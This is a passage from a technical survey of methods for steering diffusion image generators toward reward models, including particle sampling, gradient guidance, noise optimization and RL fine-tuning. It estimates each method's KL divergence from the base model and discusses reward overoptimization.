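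A finite run can also move further from the base model than its target does. Suppose a reward gives every finished image the same score but its predictions from noisy images vary. The target is then the base model, with a divergence of zero, yet the sampler still drops some particles and copies others. With an infinite number of particles, later weights would cancel these early mistakes, but with four, they can't restore a particle that has been dropped. Neither α nor m log K is therefore enough to determine how far a run has moved, because α describes a limit that the run may not approach and m log K is only an upper bound.

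### Weight degeneracy

The usual reason a run falls short of its target is weight degeneracy, in which a few particles hold almost all the weight. The standard diagnostic is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

where $W_i$ is particle i's share of the total weight. It equals K when all shares are equal and 1 when one particle holds everything. In the example it is 1.8 out of 4.

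*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes degeneracy to moving particles with the base model's own steps. If high-reward trajectories are rare under the base model, most particles are in low-reward regions at selection, and the few others receive all the weight.

Many samplers resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, which avoids needless copying. The m in the bound is then the largest number of selections that can occur. Resampling makes the weights equal again, so the effective sample size returns to K even if all K particles descend from the same ancestor. The effective sample size is therefore informative only just before a selection, and it is useful to count the distinct surviving ancestors as well.

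Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, give an example of the resulting loss of variety. They steered a generator of handwritten digits toward even numbers, using the classifier's highest score for any even digit as the reward. One particle method produced too many twos and too few fours, even with a budget of a million network evaluations. They also found, on a simple two-dimensional problem, that predictions of the clean sample are close to random at the highest noise levels. Selecting particles at those levels adds to the path KL and may do little for the final reward.

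### Feynman–Kac steering

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) combines several particle methods into one scheme, called Feynman–Kac steering. The user chooses a function, called a potential, that sets the weights. The example above uses the difference potential. The max potential uses the highest predicted score a trajectory has reached so far, and the sum potential uses the total of its predicted scores. The final weight corrects for the earlier ones, so all three converge to the same tilted distribution as K grows.

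The difference and max potentials behave differently with few particles. ImageReward scores have a practical maximum of about 2. Under the difference potential, a particle that reaches this maximum early gets low weights afterward because its score cannot improve. The max potential produced images that followed prompts better on every model in the comparison, but it left less variety among the particles.

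The main experiment used four particles, the max potential, α = 0.1 and 100 denoising steps, with selections every 20 steps and at the end. This is the case with a ceiling of 6.93 nats. Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar comparison with the same base model, number of steps and reward, ImageReward. In the table, the first three result columns come from the original experiment and the last three from the later one. HPS, a separate preference score, and GenEval, a test of whether images follow their prompts, were not used for selection.

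| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | ImageReward (2025) | HPS (2025) | GenEval (2025) | ImageReward (2026) | HPS (2026) | GenEval (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.187 | 0.245 | 0.448 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 |
| Fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 0.343 | 0.255 | 0.467 | 0.359 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.737 | 0.265 | 0.524 | 0.750 | 0.267 | 0.599 |
| Steering, 4 particles | 0.898 | 0.263 | 0.546 | 0.718 | 0.261 | 0.553 |
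| Best-of-8 | – | – | – | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 |
| Steering, 8 particles | – | – | – | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.630 |

In the original experiment, steering clearly beat best-of-4 on ImageReward but not on HPS. In the later one, it scored lower than best-of-n on all three measures, with both four and eight particles. The choice of potential may explain part of this, since Wang and colleagues used the difference potential for their own method on this model. Steering's advantage over best-of-n is not yet well established for this model. On the larger SDXL, Singhal and colleagues found that steering beat best-of-4 on ImageReward (1.298 to 1.236), HPS (0.302 to 0.296) and GenEval (0.649 to 0.635).

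Both methods beat the fine-tuned model by a wide margin. The comparison on ImageReward favors them because they optimized that score directly, whereas Diffusion-DPO trains on human comparisons of images. The fine-tuned model was also behind on GenEval, which is a fairer test. Singhal and colleagues also report that steering lets the small Stable Diffusion v2.1 outperform SDXL, which is true on ImageReward (1.006 to 0.871) and GenEval (0.629 to 0.557) but not on HPS, where SDXL leads 0.289 to 0.268.

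The original figures also give a rough estimate of the divergence. If scores are Gaussian, best-of-4 gains 1.03 standard deviations, so its gain of 0.55 implies a standard deviation of about 0.53 per prompt. The steered gain of 0.71 is then 1.33 standard deviations, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.89 nats. The image-level KL was therefore probably between 0.89 and 6.93 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4.

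Restricting particles to the base model's steps does not prevent overoptimization when K is large. Jain and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 toward the aesthetic score, using simple animal prompts and up to 100,000 network evaluations per prompt, which allows about 2,000 particles at 50 steps per image. Particle sampling reached higher scores than best-of-n or their own tree search at every compute budget, but they saw severe overoptimization on all prompts. With four selections during sampling and one at the end, the divergence from the base model can be at most 38 nats, compared with 6.6 nats for best-of-2,000. They judged overoptimization by looking at the images rather than by measuring a held-out reward, but the result is consistent with the bound, which allows repeated selection to move the output much further than best-of-n with the same compute.

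### Adding reward gradients: DAS

Particles are more efficient if the denoising steps already lead toward high rewards. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, combine selection with reward gradients in a method called DAS. Its second ingredient is tempering, which introduces the reward gradually. At noise level t, the intermediate target is

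$$\pi_t(x_t) \propto p_t(x_t)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_t}{\alpha}\, \hat r(x_t)\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the base model's distribution of noisy images and $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1. After s steps it equals $(1+\gamma)^s - 1$, up to a maximum of 1. With the usual γ of 0.008, it is 0.08 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 50, and it reaches 1 near step 90 of 100. The reward therefore has little influence while the predictions are poor.

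To propose the next state, DAS takes the base model's step and shifts its mean along the gradient of the predicted reward:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu(x_t) + \sigma_t^2\, \frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\alpha} \nabla \hat r(x_t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\right).$$

Here $\mu(x_t)$ is the mean of the base model's step. The shift approximates the proposal that would make the weights as even as possible. Writing $p$ for the base model's step and $m$ for the shifted one, the weight is

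$$w = \frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, e^{\lambda_{t-1} \hat r(x_{t-1})/\alpha}}{m(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, e^{\lambda_t \hat r(x_t)/\alpha}}.$$

The ratio $p/m$ gives less weight to moves that the base model would rarely make. As K grows, the output still converges to the tilted distribution.

With a small K, however, the m log K ceiling no longer applies, because it was derived for particles that move as the base model would. With one particle, m log K is zero, yet the gradient can push that particle arbitrarily far from the base model, and the path KL grows with the square of the push. In DAS, m log K limits only the additional shift from selecting among guided particles. The ratio $p/m$ cannot produce a natural-looking candidate if none of the particles looks natural.

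Kim and colleagues tested tempering by optimizing the aesthetic score with 1 to 32 particles and checking the results with ImageReward. Without tempering, ImageReward was low even with 32 particles. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high values of both scores, and the exact schedule made little difference. The untempered particles also moved further from the region of noisy images that the network can denoise. Weakening the early gradients helped more than using eight times as many particles, which suggests that the proposals caused the problem and selection could not correct it. Tempering also reduces the total guidance applied over a run, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from better timing and how much from weaker guidance.

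Kim and colleagues prove that when K is large, tempering never raises an upper bound on the variance of the sampler's estimates. Lowering this bound does not guarantee a lower variance, and the result does not cover runs with four particles.

They also compared DAS with best-of-n and with particle sampling without gradients or tempering, using 1 to 128 particles. The target reward was PickScore, and the held-out reward was HPSv2. DAS scored highest on both for the same amount of computing, and best-of-n improved least as computing increased. The comparison of DAS with fine-tuned models is under "Results at matched aesthetic scores".

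Gradient guidance without selection did much worse in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, it raised ImageReward from 0.187 to 0.668 but left HPS at 0.245. Adding four particles raised the scores to 1.290 and 0.268, but took 55 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 for particles alone.

The value of α in DAS is a poor measure of how far the output has moved. DAS uses α = 0.01 for the aesthetic score, so a difference of 0.1 points changes an image's relative weight by a factor of about 22,000. If scores were Gaussian with a per-prompt standard deviation of 0.5, the target's mean would be 25 points above the base model's, on a scale that ends at 10. The Gaussian assumption fails that far out, but the target must still lie near the top of what the base model can produce. Kim and colleagues choose α by trial, starting from values that give the reward gradient a size similar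 to that of ordinary classifier guidance, so in practice α is more a guidance strength than a KL budget.

### Better starting noise and trust regions

The gradient's effect in the proposal is proportional to $\sigma_t^2$, which goes to zero as the image becomes clean. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) concludes that late steps can do little to correct a badly placed particle, and uses half the computing budget to find good starting noise. It samples this noise from the normal starting distribution multiplied by $e^{\hat r(x_T)/\alpha}$. This requires useful predictions from pure noise, which the results of Jain and colleagues seem to rule out, but *Ψ-Sampler* uses FLUX, a recent model whose training straightens the path from noise to image and so makes early predictions clearer.

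The simplest way to choose starting noise is to draw N noises and keep the best K. By the same counting argument as before, this costs at most log(N/K) nats, or 3.2 nats for keeping 10 out of 250. Ψ-Sampler instead improves the starting noise by a chain of random moves,

$$x' = \rho\, x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\left(z + \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{2\alpha} \nabla \hat r(x)\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

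where ε is the step size and ρ = (1 − ε/4)/(1 + ε/4). At the team's step size of 0.5, ρ is about 0.78. A test then accepts or rejects each move so that the chain converges to the intended distribution. Without the gradient term, the move leaves Gaussian noise exactly Gaussian in any number of dimensions. This lets the chain take large steps even though FLUX starts from 65,536 random numbers. Because the moves use gradients, counting selections gives no ceiling here either.

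With equal compute, Ψ-Sampler reached an aesthetic score of 7.01, compared with 6.94 for DAS and 6.88 for keeping the best starting noises. Scores on ImageReward, which was held out, were nearly the same for Ψ-Sampler (1.171) and DAS (1.166). The benefit was larger where good images are rare, such as when the prompt asked for a specific number of objects. On those prompts, the average counting error according to a held-out model was 2.9 for Ψ-Sampler, 4.2 for DAS and 5.3 for a particle method without tempering.

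Wang and colleagues address degeneracy by learning better proposals. Their method, TRI-TSMC, trains a small network, called a twisting function, that makes promising denoising steps more likely. The ideal twisting function, $e^{v(x_t)/\alpha}$, where $v$ is the soft value, would make all weights equal.

Learning it directly is unstable, because at first a handful of particles have nearly all the weight. TRI-TSMC therefore moves in stages. If $P_i$ is the current distribution of trajectories and π the tilted one, each round looks for

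$$\min_q \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P_i) \le \epsilon.$$

The solution is $P_i$ reweighted by $w^\tau$, where $w$ is the usual weight and $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. A $\tau$ below 1 evens out the weights, and the method then trains the twisting function on the reweighted trajectories. The trust region $\varepsilon$ limits the distance from the previous round's sampler, not from the base model. It stabilizes learning but does not limit the total KL divergence from the base model, since repeated rounds can still move the output all the way to the tilted distribution.

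On Stable Diffusion v1.5, two rounds of four particles gave an ImageReward of 0.979, compared with 0.945 for best-of-8, which generates the same number of images. Neither method optimized HPS or GenEval, and best-of-8 scored higher on both, with 0.276 against 0.270 on HPS and 0.670 against 0.601 on GenEval.

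## Estimating the divergence of gradient guidance and noise optimization

Gradient guidance and noise optimization both use reward gradients, so researchers cannot bound their divergence by counting selections, as they can for particle sampling. For guidance, they can bound the divergence using quantities that the sampler already computes, but noise optimization has no comparably practical formula.

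### The path KL of guidance

Let $\hat r(x_t)$ be the reward of the predicted final image and $s$ the guidance strength. A guided step is

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu(x_t) + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \hat r(x_t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\right).$$

DAS uses the same step as its proposal, with $s = \lambda_{t-1}/\alpha$, but plain guidance has no weights or resampling to correct the result.

The base model's step has the same noise and the mean $\mu(x_t)$. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Here the distance is $\sigma_t^2 s \|\nabla \hat r\|$, so one step costs $\tfrac12 \sigma_t^2 s^2 \|\nabla \hat r\|^2$. Both samplers draw their starting noise from the same distribution, so the start costs nothing, and the path KL is the sum over steps:

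$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \frac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\, s^2\, \|\nabla \hat r(x_t)\|^2\right].$$

The expectation is over guided runs, so one can estimate it by running the guided sampler from many seeds, recording the size of the gradient at each step and averaging each run's total. The table shows the calculation for a 50-step run with invented numbers.

| Phase | Steps | σ² | Gradient size | Path KL at s = 5 (nats) | Path KL at s = 10 (nats) |
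|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Middle | 25 | 0.02 | 1 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Late | 15 | 0.005 | 2 | 3.75 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | | | 11.25 | 45 |

Best-of-n would need about 209,000 images to reach 11.25 nats. Doubling s multiplies the path KL by exactly four here because the table keeps the gradients the same size. In a real run, stronger guidance leads to different images, where the gradients may be smaller (near a maximum of the reward) or larger, so the path KL has to be measured again at each strength.

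Many implementations scale the gradient differently. For any shift $\Delta_t$ of the mean, a step adds $\|\Delta_t\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ to the KL divergence, so a shift of constant size adds more as the noise shrinks. A shift that adds 0.1 nats at σ = 0.1 adds 10 nats at σ = 0.01. Published guidance strengths are hard to compare for the same reason. Kim and colleagues rescaled the gradients of two guidance methods to the size of ordinary classifier guidance, then multiplied them by 0.2 for one and 15 for the other. A reader cannot tell from these two numbers which method moved further from the base model.

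### Why the path KL is only an upper bound

The path KL includes every push, even those that later steps undo. Suppose each step only adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a guided sampler adds 1 at one step and subtracts 1 at the next. Each push adds 2 nats to the path KL, for a total of 4 nats. But the final distribution is the same as the base model's, so the image-level KL is zero. Image generators can waste guidance in a similar way, for example when an early push changes a layout that later denoising partly restores.

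The two divergences would be nearly equal if the sampler took very small steps and followed the gradient of the soft value, divided by α. The probability of each trajectory would then change by a factor that depends only on the finished image, as in best-of-n. The predicted reward is a rough substitute for the soft value, and its errors add to the path KL without necessarily improving the image.

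The gain in reward again gives a lower limit on the image-level KL. If the invented run at s = 5 raised the mean of Gaussian scores by two standard deviations, this KL would be between 2 and 11.25 nats.

With a deterministic sampler, $\sigma_t$ is zero and the shift in the formula vanishes, so guided deterministic samplers scale the gradient term differently. From a given $x_t$, the base model can reach only one point. The guided sampler moves to a different point, which has zero probability under the base model, so the path KL is infinite. The image-level KL may still be finite because the starting noise is random, but calculating it requires the probability density of each finished image. Kim and colleagues point out that computing even one such density requires solving an ODE.

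Some stochastic samplers have the same problem at their last step. FreeDoM's published algorithm, a guidance method described below, adds no noise at that step but still applies guidance, so its path KL is infinite. Leaving the last step unguided avoids this.

### Errors in the predicted image

Guidance needs a reward for a half-finished image $x_t$, but reward models are designed for finished ones. Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), originally a method for tasks such as restoring damaged images, replaces all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ with their average, as *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. The network's predicted image estimates this average. Late in sampling, the possible images are nearly identical, so their average approximates them well. At the start, they may include beaches at noon and beaches at sunset, whose average is a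 blur that resembles neither. The reward of the blur can be far from the average reward of the sharp images, and its gradient may point in an unhelpful direction. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) also warns that the approximation may be inaccurate at the noisiest steps.

A second error arises when the network predicts the noise and the sampler calculates the clean image from that prediction. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) analyzes this error for a noisy image made of a share $t$ of clean image and $1-t$ of noise. An error in the predicted noise becomes an error $(1-t)/t$ times as large in the clean image. With 10% image and 90% noise, the factor is 9, and with 1% image it is 99. A network that predicts the clean image directly has no such factor. The factor overstates the difference somewhat, because a network can predict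 noise quite accurately when its input is almost all noise. Direct prediction also doesn't remove the blur, since even a perfect network would return the average.

These errors can push samples off the data manifold, the thin region of realistic images among all possible pixel values. Lee and Lee tested this on artificial data made of two crossed lines in up to 512 dimensions. They trained three small networks that differed only in what they predicted, and applied DPS with the same strength to each. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples stayed close to the lines when the network predicted clean data, 21.5% when it predicted velocity (the difference between clean data and noise), and 0.5% when it predicted noise.

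They also steered large image generators toward 143 bird species, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. At the same accuracy of about 26.6%, the guided images were closer to real photographs of the species when the generator predicted images (FID 32.9, where lower is better) than when it predicted noise (FID 38.1). The generators also differed in size and in whether they worked on pixels or compressed images, so the experiment with crossed lines is better evidence about the cause.

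### DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD

DPS differentiates the predicted reward through the denoising network to find how $x_t$ should change. This increases time and memory, but the main difficulty is the quality of the gradient. *FreeDoM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses essentially the same update, which worked within 100 steps on faces. On more varied images, such as those in ImageNet, the results often had little to do with the condition. The paper's remedy, called time travel, adds noise to take the image back one step, then repeats the guided step. It is used only in the middle of sampling, because the predicted image is too blurred at the start and changes little at the end. Every repeat adds its own term to the path KL.

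According to *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026), Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD) applies the gradient to the predicted clean image and restricts the change to what can be represented by the autoencoder, the network that compresses and reconstructs images. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) summarizes the theory that a change along the manifold of realistic images keeps the next noisy image where noisy versions of realistic images lie. The proof that the autoencoder supplies such a change assumes that the manifold is flat, which is at best approximately true of images.

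MPGD has a path KL too. In the sampler formula from the first section, a change $\delta_t$ in the predicted clean image moves the mean by $b_t \delta_t$ and adds $b_t^2\|\delta_t\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ to the path KL. Staying on the manifold does not limit this increase. For example, a method that turned every beach into the same realistic sunset would stay on the manifold but have a very high KL divergence.

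Kim and colleagues tested DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the aesthetic score and PickScore as target rewards. The three methods generally kept diversity and held-out rewards high but raised the target reward too little. Tang and colleagues found that loss-guided diffusion, a related method that averages the reward over many guesses at the clean image, lowered the aesthetic score from 5.367 to 5.224 even with 100 guesses per gradient.

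FreeDoM's results also depend on the base model. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) used HPSv2 as the reward for every method. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, FreeDoM raised HPSv2 from 0.250 to 0.278. On the newer FLUX, it lowered HPSv2 from 0.307 to 0.297 and the held-out ImageReward from 1.02 to 0.84, while taking 240 seconds per image instead of 15. Best-of-20 raised HPSv2 on FLUX to 0.311. The comparison may be unfair to the older methods, since DAS scored below the base model, contrary to its developers' results. Still, a low reward doesn't prove that a guided sampler has stayed near the base model, since the guidance may have made large pushes in the wrong direction.

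Xie and colleagues replace the gradients with a trained network that adjusts the generator's weights at each step. Training it on HPSv2 alone raised the HPSv2 score to 0.313 but lowered the CLIP score, which measures agreement with the prompt, from 0.275 to 0.250. Adding a penalty based on images that people preferred lowered the HPSv2 score to 0.296 and raised the CLIP score to 0.285, above the base model's.

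### Searching for better noise

The prompt and the random noise together determine the finished image. Direct noise optimization (DNO), the method of Tang and colleagues, treats the whole sampler as a function $M(z)$ of its noise $z$ and repeatedly changes $z$ to increase $r(M(z))$. DNO scores the finished image rather than a prediction of it, so it avoids prediction errors, but every update requires a full run of the sampler and a gradient through all its steps.

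Tang and colleagues used a stochastic sampler and also optimized the noise added at every step, because this reached high rewards in fewer updates than a deterministic sampler. With 50 denoising steps on Stable Diffusion v1.5, this means optimizing more than 800,000 numbers.

To define a KL divergence, imagine running the search from many random starting points for the same number of updates. Let $g(z)$ be the noise that results from starting at $z$, and $J_g$ the matrix of its derivatives. If $g$ is smooth and never sends two starting points to the same result, the divergence of the optimized noise from ordinary noise is

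$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|g(z)\|^2 - \|z\|^2}{2} - \log\left|\det J_g(z)\right|\right].$$

This is an upper bound on the image-level KL, since the same function turns both kinds of noise into images. The determinant measures how much the search squeezes different starting points together. Shrinking every number by 10% adds only 0.01 nats per number, but that comes to 170 nats over the 16,384 numbers in the starting noise alone. If every starting point led to the same image, the KL divergence would be infinite.

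Calculating this determinant exactly is infeasible for a matrix with 800,000 rows. There is also no equivalent of n, which in best-of-n limits how much more likely any image can become. The number of updates is a natural control, but its effect depends on the learning rate, the reward and the sampler. In one minute, DNO reached an aesthetic score of 5.75 with 50 denoising steps and 6.77 with 20.

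The second control is whether the noise still looks like a draw from a Gaussian. Probability density is a poor test because the all-zero vector has the highest density, yet a random draw is practically never close to it, and Stable Diffusion turns it into an image with nothing recognizable. Tang and colleagues instead cut the noise into $m$ short pieces $z_i$ of $k$ numbers each, usually two, and calculate

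$$M_1 = \left\|\frac1m \sum_i z_i\right\|, \qquad M_2 = \left\|\frac1m \sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I\right\|.$$

Both should be near zero for genuine noise. Known inequalities give upper bounds, $p_1$ and $p_2$, on the probability of values at least as large as those observed. The test shuffles the noise 100 times and takes the smallest bound as its plausibility, $P(z)$. During optimization, DNO maximizes

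$$r(M(z)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_1 + \log p_2\right],$$

where the expectation is over random shuffles and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty keeps each noise vector plausible but does not limit the KL divergence. A search could send every starting point to the same typical vector, which would eliminate all diversity without incurring a high penalty. Tang and colleagues also distinguish images that the base model would hardly ever produce from ordinary-looking images that exploit a flaw in the reward, and their penalty addresses only the first problem.

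### What happened in the DNO experiments

The clearest failure came from a reward that conflicted with the prompt. Tang and colleagues started from an image for the prompt "black duck" and optimized the average brightness of its pixels. By about update 20, $P(z)$ was close to zero and the duck looked blue, and by update 50 it was white.

They then repeated the experiment with other animals and 1,000 seeds, and also optimized darkness for prompts that asked for white animals. With the penalty, the reward rose a little more slowly, and two measures of agreement with the prompt stayed higher throughout. Part of that advantage could come from the lower reward at each update. To check this, they compared images made with and without the penalty that had nearly equal rewards, using one pair for a black rabbit optimized for brightness and one for a white chicken optimized for darkness. The penalized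 images kept the requested color better. This supports the penalty, but the comparison at equal reward used only these two pairs, not an average over the 1,000 seeds.

Rewards trained on human judgments caused fewer problems. Optimizing the aesthetic score reduced $P(z)$ much more slowly than optimizing the brightness reward, perhaps because the aesthetic score itself penalizes unnatural images. Adding the penalty hardly slowed the optimization and kept the two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and PickScore, from falling. This is encouraging, but because the held-out scores only held steady, they give little evidence that a gain of several points on the aesthetic scale is a real improvement.

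We can roughly estimate the divergence from the published scores. Tang and colleagues allowed 10 minutes for best-of-n, enough for about 300 ordinary images at 2 seconds each. If the scores are Gaussian, the best of 300 is on average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. The observed gain of 1.16 points therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.40 per prompt, which is within the range assumed earlier for the same score. The last column uses this value.

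| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | Lowest KL divergence for this gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0 |
| Best-of-n | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 4.1 |
| DNO with penalty | 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.5 |
| DNO with penalty | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 10 |
| DNO with penalty | 5 minutes | 8.59 | 32 |

The estimates for the longer runs are too high if the base model's scores have a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. Even so, they suggest that DNO moved much further from the base model than best-of-n did, although its noise remained plausible.

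### Restricting what the search can change

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, optimize the starting noise of generators that produce an image in a single step. The gradient then passes through only one step, and a run of 50 updates takes 20 to 50 seconds. ReNO limits the search by stopping early, clipping large gradients and combining four rewards. It also adds a term that favors noise of the usual length,

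$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac12\|\varepsilon\|^2,$$

where ε is the noise and $d$ the number of values in it. This check is weaker than DNO's. Tang and colleagues built a noise vector by repeating one random quarter four times. Such a vector usually has an ordinary length, but it produced a poor image and a very low $P(z)$.

The combination of rewards matters more than any one of them. With SD-Turbo, optimizing ImageReward alone raised the score on a test of correct colors from 0.55 to 0.77 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.61. Optimizing all four rewards together raised the two scores to 0.78 and 5.70, even though the aesthetic score was not one of the four. People preferred the optimized images to ordinary SD-Turbo images 77% of the time. Images from different seeds also became more varied, so 50 updates did not cause the collapse that the determinant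 can indicate. But SD-Turbo had unusually little variety to begin with, so the result may not carry over to other generators.

Null-text optimization changes part of the text input instead of the noise. Most text-to-image generators make two predictions at each step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between them. In *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025) optimize the list of numbers that represents the empty prompt. They argue that changes to this representation have to be meaningful, whereas changes to the noise can add patterns that raise the reward without improving the image.

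Their method includes a path KL penalty. Each step costs

$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{2\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\big\|\tilde\epsilon' - \tilde\epsilon\big\|^2,$$

where $\tilde\epsilon'$ and $\tilde\epsilon$ are the noise predictions with the changed and original empty prompt. The symbols $\alpha_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ are coefficients of the noise schedule, unrelated to the α of the tilted distribution. This is again the squared distance between two means divided by twice the variance, so it would allow a direct comparison with guidance.

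In practice, though, the penalty is very weak. For PickScore, the reward has a weight of 100, while the KL term has a weight that starts at 0.002 and falls to zero by about step 87 of 100. Even at the full KL weight, a gain of 0.1 in PickScore would offset a path KL of 5,000 nats. The method also draws three candidates at each step and keeps the best, and the penalty does not count this selection. By the bound for blockwise best-of-n, the selection can add up to 0.43 nats per step, or 43 over the run. Any protection against overoptimization must therefore come mostly from the restriction to the empty prompt.

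The restriction does appear to help. In the team's comparison on Stable Diffusion v1.5, PickScore was the target and the other three rewards were held out:

| Method | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Null-text optimization | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

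Null-text optimization had the highest target and held-out scores. In a blind study, 16 participants ranked its images first 42% of the time, compared with 31% for DNO and 27% for DAS.

Optimizing a reward that conflicts with image quality can still make images worse. When Kim, Gouk and Hospedales rewarded small JPEG files, null-text optimization reduced the average size from 81 to 34 kilobytes, while ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89 and the aesthetic score from 5.24 to 4.65. DNO reached 30 kilobytes, with a lower ImageReward of −1.54 and a lower aesthetic score of 3.99.

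## Estimating the divergence of reinforcement learning and reward backpropagation

Selection, guidance and noise optimization don't change the generator's weights, but they need extra computation for every image. Reinforcement learning and reward backpropagation change the weights, so the extra computation happens during training, and the trained model then makes images as fast as the base model. However, the same weights are used for every prompt, and the trained model's divergence from the base model builds up over many small updates, so it can't be calculated from a setting like the n in best-of-n.

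### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To make successful decisions more likely, reinforcement learning needs the probability of each one, which is hard to compute if the decision is a whole finished image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat every denoising step as a decision. In their method, DDPO, the model sees the prompt, the step number and the noisy image $x_t$, and it chooses $x_{t-1}$. The reward arrives only after the last step. With a stochastic sampler, each choice is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its probability is easy to compute. The basic update follows the gradient

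$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(x_0)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\right],$$

where θ stands for the weights. Raising $\log p_\theta$ moves the mean of a step toward the $x_{t-1}$ that the sampler happened to draw. DDPO first normalizes the rewards for each prompt, so the means move toward the draws behind above-average images and away from the draws behind below-average ones. This works even for rewards without a gradient, such as file size. But one score has to serve for all 50 steps, without any indication of which steps helped, so training takes many images.

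DDPO makes four updates from each batch of 256 images. After the first update, the model differs from the one that made the images, so DDPO weights each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It also clips this ratio, which removes the incentive to move it outside the range 0.9999 to 1.0001.

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023) introduced a similar method at the same time and added a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) extended the approach to flow models by converting their deterministic sampler into a stochastic one. It generates 24 images per prompt and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's mean. Training uses 10 denoising steps instead of the 40 used in normal generation, which makes it more than four times as fast. The 10-step images have blurred details and shifted colors, but ranking them still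 works well enough for training.

### Differentiating through the sampler

If the reward is differentiable, training can use its gradient directly. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole sampler as one function of the weights and the starting noise, and backpropagates the final reward's gradient through it. This method, DRaFT, learns faster than reinforcement learning because the gradient shows how each part of the image should change. It maximized the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning method DDPO.

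Backpropagating through every sampling step takes a lot of memory. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates about 1 terabyte for Stable Diffusion. Its method, AlignProp, reduces this to 15 gigabytes by training only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the frozen original ones, and by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. DRaFT also uses both techniques.

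Backpropagating through the full chain works badly even with enough memory. In DRaFT, the gradients explode as the number of steps grows, so DRaFT-K differentiates through only the last K steps. The base model scored 0.270 on HPSv2. Training through all 50 steps raised the score to 0.303, the last 10 to 0.343, the last 5 to 0.350 and the last step alone to 0.347. With full backpropagation, AlignProp's model collapsed within two epochs and then made the same image for every prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues instead draw K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. A fixed K gives earlier steps no reward signal, a bias that *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes as a trade-off for using less memory.

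Truncation does not limit the divergence. All steps share the same weights, so an update calculated from the last step also changes the first. Clark and colleagues tested this by applying the LoRA weights in only some of the sampling steps, and found that the images did not change substantially until 10 to 20 steps used them. In their aesthetic-score experiment, the methods first improved the images but eventually made them nearly identical to one another.

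### The path KL of a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned stochastic sampler draws each step from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_{\text{new}}(x_t)$, and the base model's Gaussian has mean $\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t)$ and the same variance. The path KL therefore has the same form as for gradient guidance:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\|\mu_{\text{new}}(x_t) - \mu_{\text{base}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

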